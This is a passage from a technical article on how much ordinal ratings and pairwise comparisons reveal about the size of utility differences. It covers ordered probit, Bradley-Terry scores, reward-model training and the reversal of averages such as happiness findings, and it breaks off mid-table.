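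Wixted and Mickes thought the normal model deserved more confidence because two methods had given nearly the same ratio. One fitted the normal model, and the other calculated the standard deviations directly from the ratings, treating the categories as evenly spaced. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods used the same ratings. When Rouder and colleagues simulated participants with identical memories and thresholds, the two ratios still had an average correlation of 0.77, solely because they shared sampling error. They also observed that the actual ratings were substantially skewed, so normality and even spacing could not both be true.

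### What can we recover if we don't know the shape of the noise?

If we assume nothing about the noise, we recover very little. Adams and Messick point out that we could then place the thresholds anywhere, as long as they stayed in order, and fit any ratings by spreading each category's share of readers evenly between its thresholds. A like/dislike scale is the extreme case. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) explain in *Time is Knowledge* that we learn only how much of the distribution of utility lies below a single threshold from the share of "dislike" answers, which does not fix even the distribution's mean.

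But if we assume that the noise is additive and has the same distribution for every story, we can show that the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C without knowing the distribution's shape. In the table, 15.9% of readers give A one star, and 15.9% give B two stars or fewer, so the first threshold must be as far from A's mean as the second threshold is from B's. B is therefore above A by the width of the two-star category. Likewise, 2.3% of readers give B one star and 2.3% give C two stars or fewer, so C is above B by the same amount.

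Three stories will rarely match this closely. We could look for matches among thousands of stories or vary something that changes utility by known amounts. Suppose a site charges randomly chosen fees for the same story, readers rate the experience as a whole, and each dollar lowers utility by one unit. If 30% of readers give one star when the fee is $5, and 30% give two stars or fewer when it is $2, then the $3 increase in the fee offsets the move from the second threshold to the first, so the two-star category is $3 wide. If story B at $6 gets the same ratings as story A at $2, B's mean utility is $4 higher.

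Klein and Sherman (2002), in *Shift Restrictions and Semiparametric Estimation in Ordered Response Models*, turned this reasoning into an estimation method. We can plot the share of readers who give at most one star against the fee, and do the same for at most two stars. If the noise is independent of the fee, the two curves differ only by a sideways shift, and the length of the shift is the distance between the thresholds. This identifies the thresholds up to location and scale, as in ordered probit, but without assuming a formula for F.

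Lewbel (2002), in *Ordered Response Threshold Estimation*, found a simpler way to obtain the distance. As the fee rises, each reader's rating falls through the two-star category, and the range of fees over which they give two stars equals the width of that category. We can therefore find the width in dollars by adding up, over all fees, the share of readers who give two stars at each fee. If thresholds vary randomly between readers, this method gives the average width, as long as the variation is unrelated to the fee.

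These methods need more from the data than ordered probit does. Liu and Yu (2024), in *Simple Semiparametric Estimation of Ordered Response Models*, set out conditions under which a three-category model identifies the coefficients, the distance between the thresholds and the whole distribution of the noise. In the example of the fee, the main ones are:

- The noise is independent of the fee, which random assignment makes more credible.
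- The fee varies continuously, rather than taking only a few values.
- Fees vary widely enough to offset any amount of noise that a reader might have.

The last condition is hard to meet. Some readers would give a bad story one star even if it were free, and would give it two only if the site paid them to read it.

We also cannot replace independence with the much weaker assumption that the noise averages zero at every fee, because with like/dislike answers that assumption alone gives no information about how the fee affects utility. The answers show what share of the noise lies beyond the threshold but not how far beyond, so we can always move some of it further out until the average is zero. Assuming that the median is zero works better because a median depends only on shares. This assumption identifies the relative effects of the fee and other influences if at least one of them varies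 widely enough. Independence remains a common assumption, according to *Multivariate Ordered Discrete Response Models with Lattice Structures* (2025), though some methods let the spread of the noise depend on the observed influences.

We can test parts of the assumption. If the noise has the same distribution for every story, a story with more one-star ratings than another can't also have more five-star ratings. If a divisive story has more of both, the spreads differ. If the noise is independent of the fee, the horizontal distance between the two curves must be the same at every height, whether we measure it where 10% of readers give low ratings or where 60% do.

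We can't test whether a dollar lowers utility by the same amount at every level of liking. Exponentiating utility and the thresholds leaves every rating unchanged, but a dollar then lowers utility more for a reader who likes the story more. The assumption that utility falls in a straight line as the fee rises now determines the gaps in utility, as the normal distribution did before, so the gaps are only as trustworthy as that assumption.

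Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing*, showed that neither the formula linking utility to what we observe nor the distribution of the noise has to come from a family chosen in advance, so we don't need to assume a straight line. We still need restrictions on the formula's general shape to rule out the increasing transformations. For instance, if we assume that doubling all the observed influences doubles utility, we can no longer cube utility, because doubling them would then multiply it by eight. This assumption is weaker than a specific formula, but it still concerns the size of utility differences.

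### How much does one rating reveal?

Suppose we accept ordered probit and already know the thresholds from past ratings. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, study a company in this position, which must decide which products to ask customers about and on what scale. They call an item's mean utility across customers its value, w, and set the standard deviation of the noise to 1. They measure what one rating reveals about w by its Fisher information:

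I(w) = Σ [φ(lower threshold − w) − φ(upper threshold − w)]² / [Φ(upper threshold − w) − Φ(lower threshold − w)].

The sum runs over the categories, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the probability below that point. The denominator is the probability of the category, and the numerator is the square of the rate at which that probability changes with w. For large n, the typical error in an estimate of w from n ratings is about 1/√(n × I(w)). A rating always gives less information than observing the customer's utility directly, which would give 1.

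Take a like/dislike scale with its threshold at 0 and an item with a value of 0. Each answer has a probability of ½, and φ(0) is 0.399, so each category contributes 0.399²/0.5, or 0.318. The total is 0.64. For a five-point scale with thresholds at −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, which Hu and colleagues use in their simulations, the same calculation gives 0.91. Both scales reveal less about items further from the thresholds:

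| Item's value | Like/dislike | Five-point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

With 100 ratings of an item whose value is 0, the typical error is about 0.13 on the like/dislike scale and 0.10 on the five-point scale. If the item's value is 2, the errors are 0.28 and 0.15. Nearly everyone likes such an item, so we learn little from another "like", whereas the five-point scale still separates customers who give it four from those who give it five.

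A single rating reduces our uncertainty about an item's value only modestly. Suppose we initially believe that the value is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One like/dislike answer reduces the standard deviation to 0.83, and one five-point rating reduces it to about 0.75 on average. Observing the customer's exact utility would reduce it only to 0.71, because one customer's tastes are a noisy guide to everyone's.

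Hu and colleagues set the thresholds and values to match real film ratings from the website MovieLens, then measured the information in each type of answer at the boundary between the ten best films and the rest. It was 0.78 for a five-point rating and 0.45 for a like/dislike answer. The five-point rating therefore gave about 1.7 times as much information per answer, partly because most people liked all the films near that boundary.

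This kind of precision concerns an item's place on a scale with additive normal noise. Collecting more ratings would locate A, B and C more exactly at 0, 1 and 2, or equally at 1.65, 4.48 and 12.18. A company that only wants to stock the best item needs only the order, which is the same on both scales. But Hu and colleagues judge a questionnaire by the expected utility that customers lose when the company picks the wrong items. Choosing B instead of C loses as much utility as choosing A instead of B on the first scale, and 2.7 times as much on the second, so which items to ask about next can depend on the scale.

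## What do Bradley-Terry scores identify?

We can avoid thresholds by showing readers two stories at a time and asking which they prefer. Most researchers turn these choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Sports analysts use it to rank teams, and AI developers use it to rank chatbots and train reward models.

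The model gives every story a positive strength, and a story's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = (strength of A)/(strength of A + strength of B).

A story of strength 3 therefore beats a story of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons, at odds of 3 to 1. Researchers usually work with a story's score, which is the natural logarithm of its strength. If d is A's score minus B's, the formula becomes

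P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ),

so the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that one story beats the other.

We can derive the same formula from noisy utility. Suppose a reader's liking for a story at the moment of choosing is its utility plus random noise, and the reader picks whichever story they like more at that moment. A then beats B unless the noise favours B by more than the utility gap, so

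P(A beats B) = F(utility of A − utility of B),

where F is the choice link, the function that turns a utility gap into a probability of winning. Its shape depends on the noise, which is additive, as in ordinal regression. If the noise for each story is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then F is logistic and we get the Bradley-Terry model. If the noise is normal, F is the normal distribution function and we get the Thurstone-Mosteller model.

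### What fixes the zero and the unit?

The win rates depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction. The usual conventions for choosing the constant are to set one item's score to 0 or to make all the scores sum to 0 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

Bradley-Terry scores are identified up to a single constant only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. If readers compare novels with novels and poems with poems, but never a novel with a poem, we can add 10 to every novel's score without changing how well the scores fit the data. Each group then has its own free constant, and we can't tell whether the best novel would beat the worst poem. Enough comparisons between one novel and one poem would let us put both groups on the same scale.

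The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is the log-odds that one item beats the other, which equals the utility gap divided by the size of the noise in readers' choices. Doubling both the utility gaps and the noise therefore leaves every win rate unchanged. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, a score gap of about 1. If readers become half as noisy, perhaps because they read more carefully, the gap becomes 2 and A wins 88% of the time, though nobody likes A any more than before. We therefore can't compare score gaps between two groups of readers unless we know that they are equally noisy. Within one group, the ratio of two score gaps equals the ratio of the utility gaps if the noise is logistic and equally large for every pair.

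Bradley-Terry data can also have no finite best-fitting scores. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, a larger score gap always makes that result more likely, so no finite gap fits those ten results best. Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, however we divide the stories into two groups, some story in each group has beaten some story in the other. There are therefore no finite best-fitting scores when a whole group of stories never loses to the rest, just as when a single story is unbeaten.

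Analysts can keep the scores finite by adding a prior belief about how large gaps tend to be, but the scores then depend partly on that belief. If our prior for the gap between A and B is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable gap after A wins ten straight comparisons is 1.6. If the standard deviation is 3, the most probable gap is 3.3.

### What changes when we turn ratings into wins?

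We can turn existing ratings into wins by counting the higher-rated story as the winner. The user who gave A two stars, B four and C five then provides three wins: C over B, C over A and B over A. Ratings of one, two and five stars would give the same wins. Any relabelling that keeps a user's stars distinct and in order leaves that user's wins unchanged, which is useful if users space their categories differently. But the conversion also discards the gaps between the ratings, and we can't recover them from this user's wins, because C never loses and the scores therefore diverge.

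With many readers, their disagreements determine the score gaps instead. But the thresholds still matter, because they determine how often two stories tie. Take stories A, B and C from the ordered probit example, whose mean utilities were 0, 1 and 2. If readers compared the stories directly, with independent noise for each, B would beat A 76% of the time and C would beat B equally often, so the two score gaps would be equal, like the gaps in mean utility.

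Now suppose we have only the five-star ratings. A and B tie 24% of the time, and B and C tie 38% of the time, mainly because the four-star category is so wide. If we discard the ties, B beats A in 81% of the remaining cases and C beats B in 83%, which gives score gaps of 1.47 and 1.62. If we count each tie as half a win for each story, the gaps are 1.03 and 0.88. The gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B when we discard ties but smaller when we count them as half-wins, even though the utilities are evenly spaced.

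### What if the choice link is not logistic?

Suppose readers compare three new stories directly, and A beats B 73% of the time while B beats C 88% of the time. To find the utility gaps, we have to run these percentages backwards through a choice link. Here are the results for three links:

| Choice link | Gap from A to B | Gap from B to C | Second gap ÷ first | Predicted rate for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
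| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Normal | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 | 96% |
| Cauchy | 0.88 | 2.53 | 2.9 | 91% |

The Cauchy distribution has long tails, so very large noise is fairly common. A story therefore needs a much bigger lead to win 88% of the time under a Cauchy link. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable.

Comparing A with C partly tests the choice of link, because the links predict different results. But even if we knew the first two rates exactly, we would need about 200 comparisons of A with C before the Cauchy and logistic predictions differed by two standard errors, and about 1,500 before the logistic and normal predictions did. Separating the logistic from the normal matters less, because they give nearly the same gaps.

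The test also covers only the links we thought of trying. If A beats C 95% of the time, the logistic link fits, but so do countless others. We could make the second gap 1.1 or 50 times the first and still draw a rising curve through the three win rates. With three stories and an unknown link, we learn only that the second gap is larger.

Some win rates would rule out every link of this kind. Under any such link, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, fails if preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The test becomes more demanding with more stories. Ten stories have 45 pairwise win rates, and any such model must fit them with only nine independent score differences and a link.

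With enough stories, we can recover the gaps without knowing the link. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, define a utility function as one for which A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when the utility gap from B up to A is at least as large as the gap from D up to C. Such a function can exist only if the win rates meet what they call the quadruple condition: if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D. The reason is simple algebra, because

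u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D)

rearranges to

u(A) − u(C) ≥ u(B) − u(D).

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gérard Debreu gave conditions under which the utility function does exist. Davidson and Marschak state them as the quadruple condition and two others. First, the items must be plentiful, so that if one story beats A 40% of the time and another beats it 60% of the time, others beat it at every rate in between. Second, the rate at which one story beats another must depend continuously on how each fares against a third. No story may win every time. The utility function is then unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the choice probabilities give cardinal information.

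The method resembles Suppes and Winet's search for halfway stories. We look for a story M that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C. M is then halfway between them in utility, whichever link is correct. We can repeat this to locate B, which is 67% of the way up from C to A under the logistic link, 66% under the normal and 74% under the Cauchy. The first four halfway stories are at 50%, 75%, 62.5% and 68.75%. B usually beats the fourth story if the Cauchy link is correct and usually loses to it if the logistic or normal link is correct.

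Real datasets rarely have so many stories or such exact win rates, but we can still estimate the link from them. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, then replaces the logistic curve with the non-decreasing curve that best fits the observed win rates. It then re-estimates the scores using the new curve, and can repeat both steps. In tests on simulated players with a Cauchy link and on real results from football, baseball and tennis, this method ranked players better than the ordinary model in most cases and often predicted unseen results better, although too many rounds of updating made the predictions worse.

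Yamasaki attributes the gain with large simulated samples to correcting the wrong link. With small samples, the ordinary model overfitted, whereas the new one could leave two players tied when it had too little data to rank them. But a method can rank and predict well without getting the score gaps right. Wherever the fitted line is flat, different gaps predict the same win rate, so we can't tell from the comparisons which gap is correct.

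Even if we know the link exactly, the sizes of the gaps depend on the convention of measuring them by subtraction, as they did when people compared gaps directly. In the logistic example, A, B and C have scores of about 3, 2 and 0, so the lower gap is twice the upper one. Their strengths are 19.8, 7.3 and 1, so the lower gap is half the upper one when measured by strength. Fang and colleagues call the score utility, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, use the word for the strength. Debreu's result makes utility unique only if we require equal differences to produce equal win rates.

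### Do people choose more often what they prefer more strongly?

That requirement comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Davidson and Marschak quote an old adage from the field, that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". To explain the exception, they point out that people always choose six cents over five and $5,000 over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal gaps here too, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000.

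*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes the same objection to training AI on comparisons. An answer with an obvious spelling error loses nearly every time to the same answer without it, and so does an answer with dangerous medical advice when compared with an accurate one. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally important.

The problem remains even if we exclude rates of exactly 0 and 1, as the adage suggests. Suppose the misspelled answer loses 99% of the time and the dangerous one 99.9% of the time. The score gaps are then 4.6 and 6.9, so avoiding the dangerous advice seems only 1.5 times as important as fixing the spelling. This happens because the noise differs between the pairs. Two answers that differ by one word share everything else that might sway a reader, so even a tiny difference in utility decides the choice. Conversely, if the medical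 error is subtle, people without training may choose the dangerous answer half the time, which gives a score gap of zero.

Davidson and Marschak offer a way to check this without relying on intuitions about importance. They prove that, under a further condition on how people choose between coin tosses, A beats B at least as often as C beats D exactly when people choose a coin toss between A and D over one between B and C at least half the time. So if the spelling correction and the medical correction win equally often, people should be indifferent between two tosses. The first yields either the correctly spelled answer or the dangerous advice, and the second yields either the misspelled answer or the accurate advice. Almost everyone would choose the second, so in this case the gaps inferred from frequencies do not match those inferred from gambles.

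*ResponseRank* (2025) offers one defence of the frequency reading. A Bradley-Terry model is trained to predict choice probabilities accurately, and because these depend on utility differences, the model has to learn the differences and not just the order. The paper adds that if the learned differences were arbitrary, AI systems trained on them would probably perform badly. This is a good reason to think that the scores capture the log-odds of people's choices. But the defence depends on the assumption that the log-odds reflect how strongly people prefer one thing to another, which is the point in dispute.

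*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) offers a better defence, because it explains why the intensity of a preference would affect how often a person chooses each option. In its example, a person chooses between four QR codes, with 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares, and receives one euro for every black square in the chosen code. With no time to look, the person's choices reveal only which code catches the eye. With unlimited time, the person counts the squares and always takes the best code, so the choices reveal only the order. But with a few seconds, the person can check only a handful of squares in each code, so they confuse 229 with 232 more often than 229 with 248. The frequency of these mistakes reveals the size of the gaps.

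In their model, the log-odds of choosing A over B after t seconds are

(u(A) − u(B))/λ(t) + bias towards A − bias towards B,

where λ(t) is the amount of noise, which shrinks as people get more time. The biases are whatever draws people to an item before they have thought about it. We can remove them by subtracting the log-odds at zero seconds. Suppose 60% of readers choose A over B at a glance because of its cover, and 80% choose it after ten seconds. The log-odds have risen from 0.41 to 1.39, or by 0.98. If readers choose B over C 50% of the time at a glance and 80% of the time after ten seconds, the log-odds have risen by 1.39. The final percentages are the same, but by this measure readers prefer B to C more strongly than they prefer A to B.

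Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call u a psychometric utility. Its values show which items a person prefers, its differences show how strongly, and the absolute size of a difference shows how easy the comparison is. They prove that if people choose according to the model, u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The central condition is that the deadline must not change the order of the gaps. If the evidence for A over B is stronger than the evidence for C over D after five seconds, it must also be stronger after a minute.

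This condition makes the frequency reading testable. People can spot a spelling error at once but need time to judge medical advice, so the spelling correction might win more reliably than the medical one with a five-second limit and less reliably with ten minutes. If so, the condition fails and no psychometric utility fits the choices. The frequency reading is therefore most credible when every comparison is about equally hard apart from the size of the utility gap, as with the QR codes. We can check this by varying the deadline or using other evidence, such as how long people take to choose.

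### What if people compare each pair only once?

Everything so far has assumed that we know how often one item beats another, but a single person's choice probabilities may be impossible to observe. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak offered people the same pairs of bets repeatedly, and the participants almost always repeated their earlier choice, so nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1. The participants' remarks led the researchers to suspect that people remembered what they had chosen. In the main experiment, 17 students therefore made 319 choices each without seeing any pair twice, and the researchers tested only whether choices from different pairs were consistent with a utility function.

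Developers who train reward models also typically get one comparison per pair of responses, as Sun and colleagues point out. They contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard where people had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times. Each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty for estimating its score. A training set for a reward model might have N responses and only N/2 comparisons. If we gave each response its own score, each pair would form a separate group with one unbeaten response, so the estimated score gap within each pair would be infinite.

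Reward models avoid this by calculating scores from features of the text, usually with a neural network, so that similar responses get similar scores. A predicted win rate of 73% then roughly means that the higher-scoring response won 73% of comparisons between similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that the differences between a network's scores converge to the true differences as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true scores vary smoothly with the features and that the probability of choosing one response over another is a logistic function of the difference between their true scores.

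Score gaps can be estimated more precisely when the two responses have similar win rates. A small error in the estimated win rate produces an error in the score gap four times as large when the win rate is 50%, and about 100 times as large when it is 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses of similar quality if the goal is to estimate score gaps.

One comparison per pair also changes what the noise represents. Sun and colleagues show that we can derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators who are each perfectly consistent but have different biases, so the win rate is the share of annotators who prefer a response. If every annotator slightly prefers A to B, A wins every time and the score gap is infinite. If 73% of annotators strongly prefer A and the rest slightly prefer B, the gap is only 1. The model rules out such cases by assuming that the biases have the same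 spread for every pair. With one anonymous choice per pair, we can't check this assumption for any particular pair.

### What do comparisons reveal about rewards over many steps?

AI systems often take many steps in a row. A reward function gives each step a number, and a sequence's return is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with less weight on later ones. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove, for three cases, how much we could learn about these rewards from unlimited comparisons.

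If annotators always choose the sequence with the higher return, we learn only the order of the returns from their choices. How precisely this order determines the rewards depends on the task. In some tasks, any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero would produce the same choices. In others, because of how rewards add up, only multiplying them by a positive constant would.

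In the second case, annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a known amount of noise. Comparisons of complete sequences then determine their returns up to one additive constant. If annotators also compare fragments of any length, including single steps and empty sequences, we can work out the reward of every possible step. An empty sequence has a return of 0, which fixes the constant.

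In the third case, annotators choose between lotteries over complete sequences and maximize expected utility. Their choices then determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

We learn more from annotators who make mistakes than from those who don't. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If annotators pressed the wrong button 10% of the time regardless of the difference in returns, the better sequence would win 90% of comparisons, and we would again learn only the order.

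The missing information can change which behaviour is best, as it did in the choice between story B and a coin toss. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that always earns 0 and a risky one that has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9, but annotators who never make mistakes rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

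Knox and colleagues' second example shows that even the additive constant can matter. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal, so its best plan is to get there quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, it gains 1 point per step instead, and its best plan is never to arrive. But if annotators only compare stretches of behaviour with the same number of steps, the extra points cancel out and every win rate stays the same. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing comparisons between fragments of different lengths. In Knox and colleagues' grid-world experiments, reward learning failed badly until they added a workaround.

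The third failure concerns the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. Knox and colleagues say that annotators compare single steps in the best-known methods for training language models. The discount factor doesn't affect choices between single steps, so we can't infer it from these comparisons, although changing it can change the best plan.

Knox and colleagues propose that annotators respond to regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best available one. They prove that comparisons based on regret identify the best plans even if annotators make no mistakes. In the first example, such an annotator would favour the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe one when it is 9, whatever the outcome of the gamble, so the comparison is effectively between lotteries. But annotators have to recognise good decisions, which is harder where they lack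 expertise.

Sun and colleagues argue that many developers don't need the gaps between scores. If a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any increasing transformation of the scores selects the same response. They therefore propose order consistency as the goal: the learned scores should rank responses as the true scores do. A Bradley-Terry model can achieve this, but so can an ordinary classifier that predicts from a response alone whether it won or lost. In the published version, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), they report comparing the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. Their argument holds for picking the best of several known responses, but not for Knox and colleagues' risky action, where the order of the outcomes doesn't determine the best choice.

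The two goals also call for different comparisons. Close contests are better for measuring gaps, but annotators judge the order more reliably when the responses differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues calculate that, if two responses to the same prompt typically differ little in quality relative to the annotators' noise, annotators might pick the better one only 67% of the time. If the spread in quality were about three times as large, they would pick it 84% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise finds that rewards with large margins are easier to learn.

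## Can averages of ratings put things in the wrong order?

We need only the order of several known responses to pick the best one. Comparing two authors or AI systems is harder because each produces many stories, and readers like some far more than others. Review sites and researchers usually compare averages. But an average depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so stretching part of the utility scale can change which average is higher without changing the order of the stories.

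Bond and Lang's two invented groups from earlier illustrate the problem. From "very happy" down to "not too happy", the answers are 20%, 25% and 55% in group A and 15%, 30% and 55% in group B. If we score the answers 2, 1 and 0, A averages 0.65 and B 0.60. Any other scores that rise with happiness would also give A the higher average, because the only difference between the groups is that A has 5 percentage points more people in the top category and 5 fewer in the middle one.

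Now suppose that both groups share the same thresholds, which we set to 0 and 1, and that happiness is normally distributed in each group with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. For group A,

Φ(−μ/σ) = 0.55 and Φ((1 − μ)/σ) = 0.80,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It reaches 0.55 at 0.126 and 0.80 at 0.842, so −μ/σ is 0.126 and (1 − μ)/σ is 0.842. Subtracting the first from the second gives 1/σ = 0.716, so A's standard deviation is 1.40 and its mean is −0.18. If we replace 0.80 with 0.85, we get a standard deviation of 1.10 and a mean of −0.14 for B. B now has the higher mean, even though A gave the better answers.

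This happens because fewer people in A chose the middle category, which implies that happiness varies more in A. Since over half of each group falls below the lower threshold, the greater variation lowers the mean. With normal or logistic distributions, answers and means conflict like this when the median answer is in an end category. The example is unusual because the median answer in American happiness surveys is usually in the middle category. But Bond and Lang's theorem applies even when the answers and the estimated means agree.

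### Why can stretching the scale reverse two means?

The theorem compares two groups with the same thresholds, and makes three assumptions about their utilities:

- Utility has no upper or lower limit.
- Each distribution is continuous, with some probability at every level of utility.
- The two distributions have the same shape and differ only in their centre m and spread s.

Unless the estimated spreads are exactly equal, some increasing transformation of utility fits the ratings equally well and reverses the order of the means.

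To see why, plot the share of each group below every level of utility. The two curves cross at

u* = (m_B × s_A − m_A × s_B)/(s_A − s_B).

In the example they cross at 0, because 55% of each group lies below 0. A has the larger spread, so it has more people far below 0 and far above it.

The difference between the means is the area between the curves, counting the area on one side of the crossing as positive and the area on the other as negative:

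μ_B − μ_A = ∫ [F_A(u) − F_B(u)] du,

where F_A(u) is the share of A below u. The area below 0 favours B by 0.139 and the area above 0 favours A by 0.101, so B leads by 0.038. Now double every utility above 0 and leave the rest alone. The upper threshold moves from 1 to 2, so everyone still gives the same answer. But the area that favours A doubles, and A now leads by 0.30 to 0.23. The same method works for any two curves that cross, because we can enlarge the area on one side as much as we like.

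If the spreads were equal, the curves would never cross and no stretching could reverse the means. But estimates of the spreads from large samples are almost never exactly equal, and a test that finds no difference between them does not prove they are equal. The theorem doesn't cover how much stretching a reversal takes, though. For a given gap between the means, nearly equal spreads put the crossing far out in one tail, so only extreme stretching will reverse the means.

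Exponential transformations give a simple measure of how much is needed. If u is normally distributed, e^(cu) has a lognormal distribution, with mean

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2),

and −e^(−cu) has mean

−exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2).

With a positive c, the first transformation stretches the top of the scale, which helps the group with the larger spread. The second stretches the bottom, which hurts that group. Whichever group leads, one of the two can therefore reverse the order. The means are equal when

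c = 2 × |μ_A − μ_B| / |σ_A² − σ_B²|.

For the two invented groups, c is only 0.10, so A again has the higher average if each unit of happiness is worth just over 10% more than the unit below it.

### What happened to nine findings about happiness?

In a 2018 appendix, Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings. They first looked for comparisons that hold whatever the distribution of happiness. On a three-category scale, this requires that nobody in the happier group chooses the bottom category and nobody in the other group chooses the top one. It also requires that the share of the happier group in the top category is at least as large as the share of the other group in the middle one. None of the data met these conditions.

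They then assumed normal distributions and looked for exponential transformations that changed each result. To judge how extreme these transformations were, they compared the skew of the resulting happiness distributions with the skew of American incomes and the greater skew of American wealth.

| Finding under the normal model | Effect of stretching | Skew involved |
|---|---|---|
| Americans became slightly less happy as national income rose | Stretching the bottom reverses it | Less than incomes |
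| Unemployment costs 1.7 times as much happiness as inflation, per percentage point | Stretching the top makes the costs equal | Less than incomes |
| Moving to a less poor area made families happier | Stretching the top reverses it | Less than incomes |
| Married men are happier than single men | Stretching the top reverses it | Less than incomes |
| Married women are happier than single women | Stretching the bottom reverses it | Far more than wealth |
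| People living with children are less happy than those without | Stretching the bottom reverses it | About the same as wealth |
| American women became less happy relative to men | Stretching the bottom makes the trend statistically insignificant, then reverses it | Less than incomes for the first, more than wealth for the second |
| Disability makes people less happy | Stretching the top reverses it | More than wealth |
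| Happiness is U-shaped over life in most of 12 European countries | Stretching either end changes the shape in several countries | The same as wealth |
| Some countries are happier than others | Rankings with the top and the bottom stretched have a correlation of only 0.19 | The same as wealth |

The table has ten rows because it lists marriage separately for men and women, whom it affects differently. Only the findings on disability and married women held under every exponential transformation that produced a distribution no more skewed than American wealth. In the ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria came first when the top of the scale was stretched and last when the bottom was stretched, while Uzbekistan stayed between second and eighth.

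The housing result comes from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered randomly chosen families in poor areas vouchers to move somewhere less poor. Of those who moved, 26.2% were "very happy" and 17.4% "not too happy", against 24.2% and 28.8% of comparable families in the control group. The movers gave better answers at both ends of the scale, and their estimated mean is higher (0.60 against 0.44). But their standard deviation is lower (0.63 against 0.79), so the two curves cross at 1.20, inside the "very happy" category. Under the normal model, the happiest people in the control group are therefore happier than the happiest movers. If we stretch the top of the scale enough, the control group's average becomes higher than the movers'.

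Bond and Lang suggest that a few people might have been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood and lost something irreplaceable by moving. That could be true, but the survey gives no direct evidence of it, because everyone whose happiness is above the upper threshold gives the same answer.

### Can rounding alone reverse an average?

Average ratings can put systems in the wrong order even if the utility scale is known and the thresholds are evenly spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove this for raters who round each utility up to a whole number of stars, as in their earlier example. A system's average rating is its average utility plus the average amount added by rounding. If system X has the higher average utility, system Y still gets the higher average rating when rounding adds more to Y's average than to X's and this difference exceeds the difference in utility.

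Suppose every story by X has a utility of 2.9, while half of Y's stories have a utility of 2.1 and half 3.1. X's average utility is 2.9 and Y's is 2.6. But X's stories all get three stars, while half of Y's get three and half get four, so Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 stars to 3. Rounding up adds less than one star, so it can reverse the order only when the systems' average utilities are less than one star apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that gaps this small are common, because new systems often improve only slightly on old ones.

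They also tested averages on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Earlier research led them to expect raters to prefer each size to the next smaller one, to prefer human stories to the smallest model's, and to see no difference between human stories and the largest model's. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two of these five expectations and put the largest model significantly above the human writers. All five expectations held when raters instead saw samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer each one.

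This experiment is weaker evidence against averages than the proof is. The raters may have liked the largest model's stories best, in which case the average was right. Even if the averages were wrong, the experiment does not show that rounding was the cause, because the second method also asked raters a different question.

### Does ordinal regression fix the order?

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) uses simulations to show that researchers who treat ratings as evenly spaced measurements can find a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or get the order of two means backwards.

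One example can produce all three. Suppose a five-star scale has thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and utilities are normally distributed. Film A has a mean utility of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its average rating is 4.32. Film B divides viewers more, with a standard deviation of 2. Here is what happens as its mean utility rises:

| B's mean utility | B's average rating | Error in comparing it with A |
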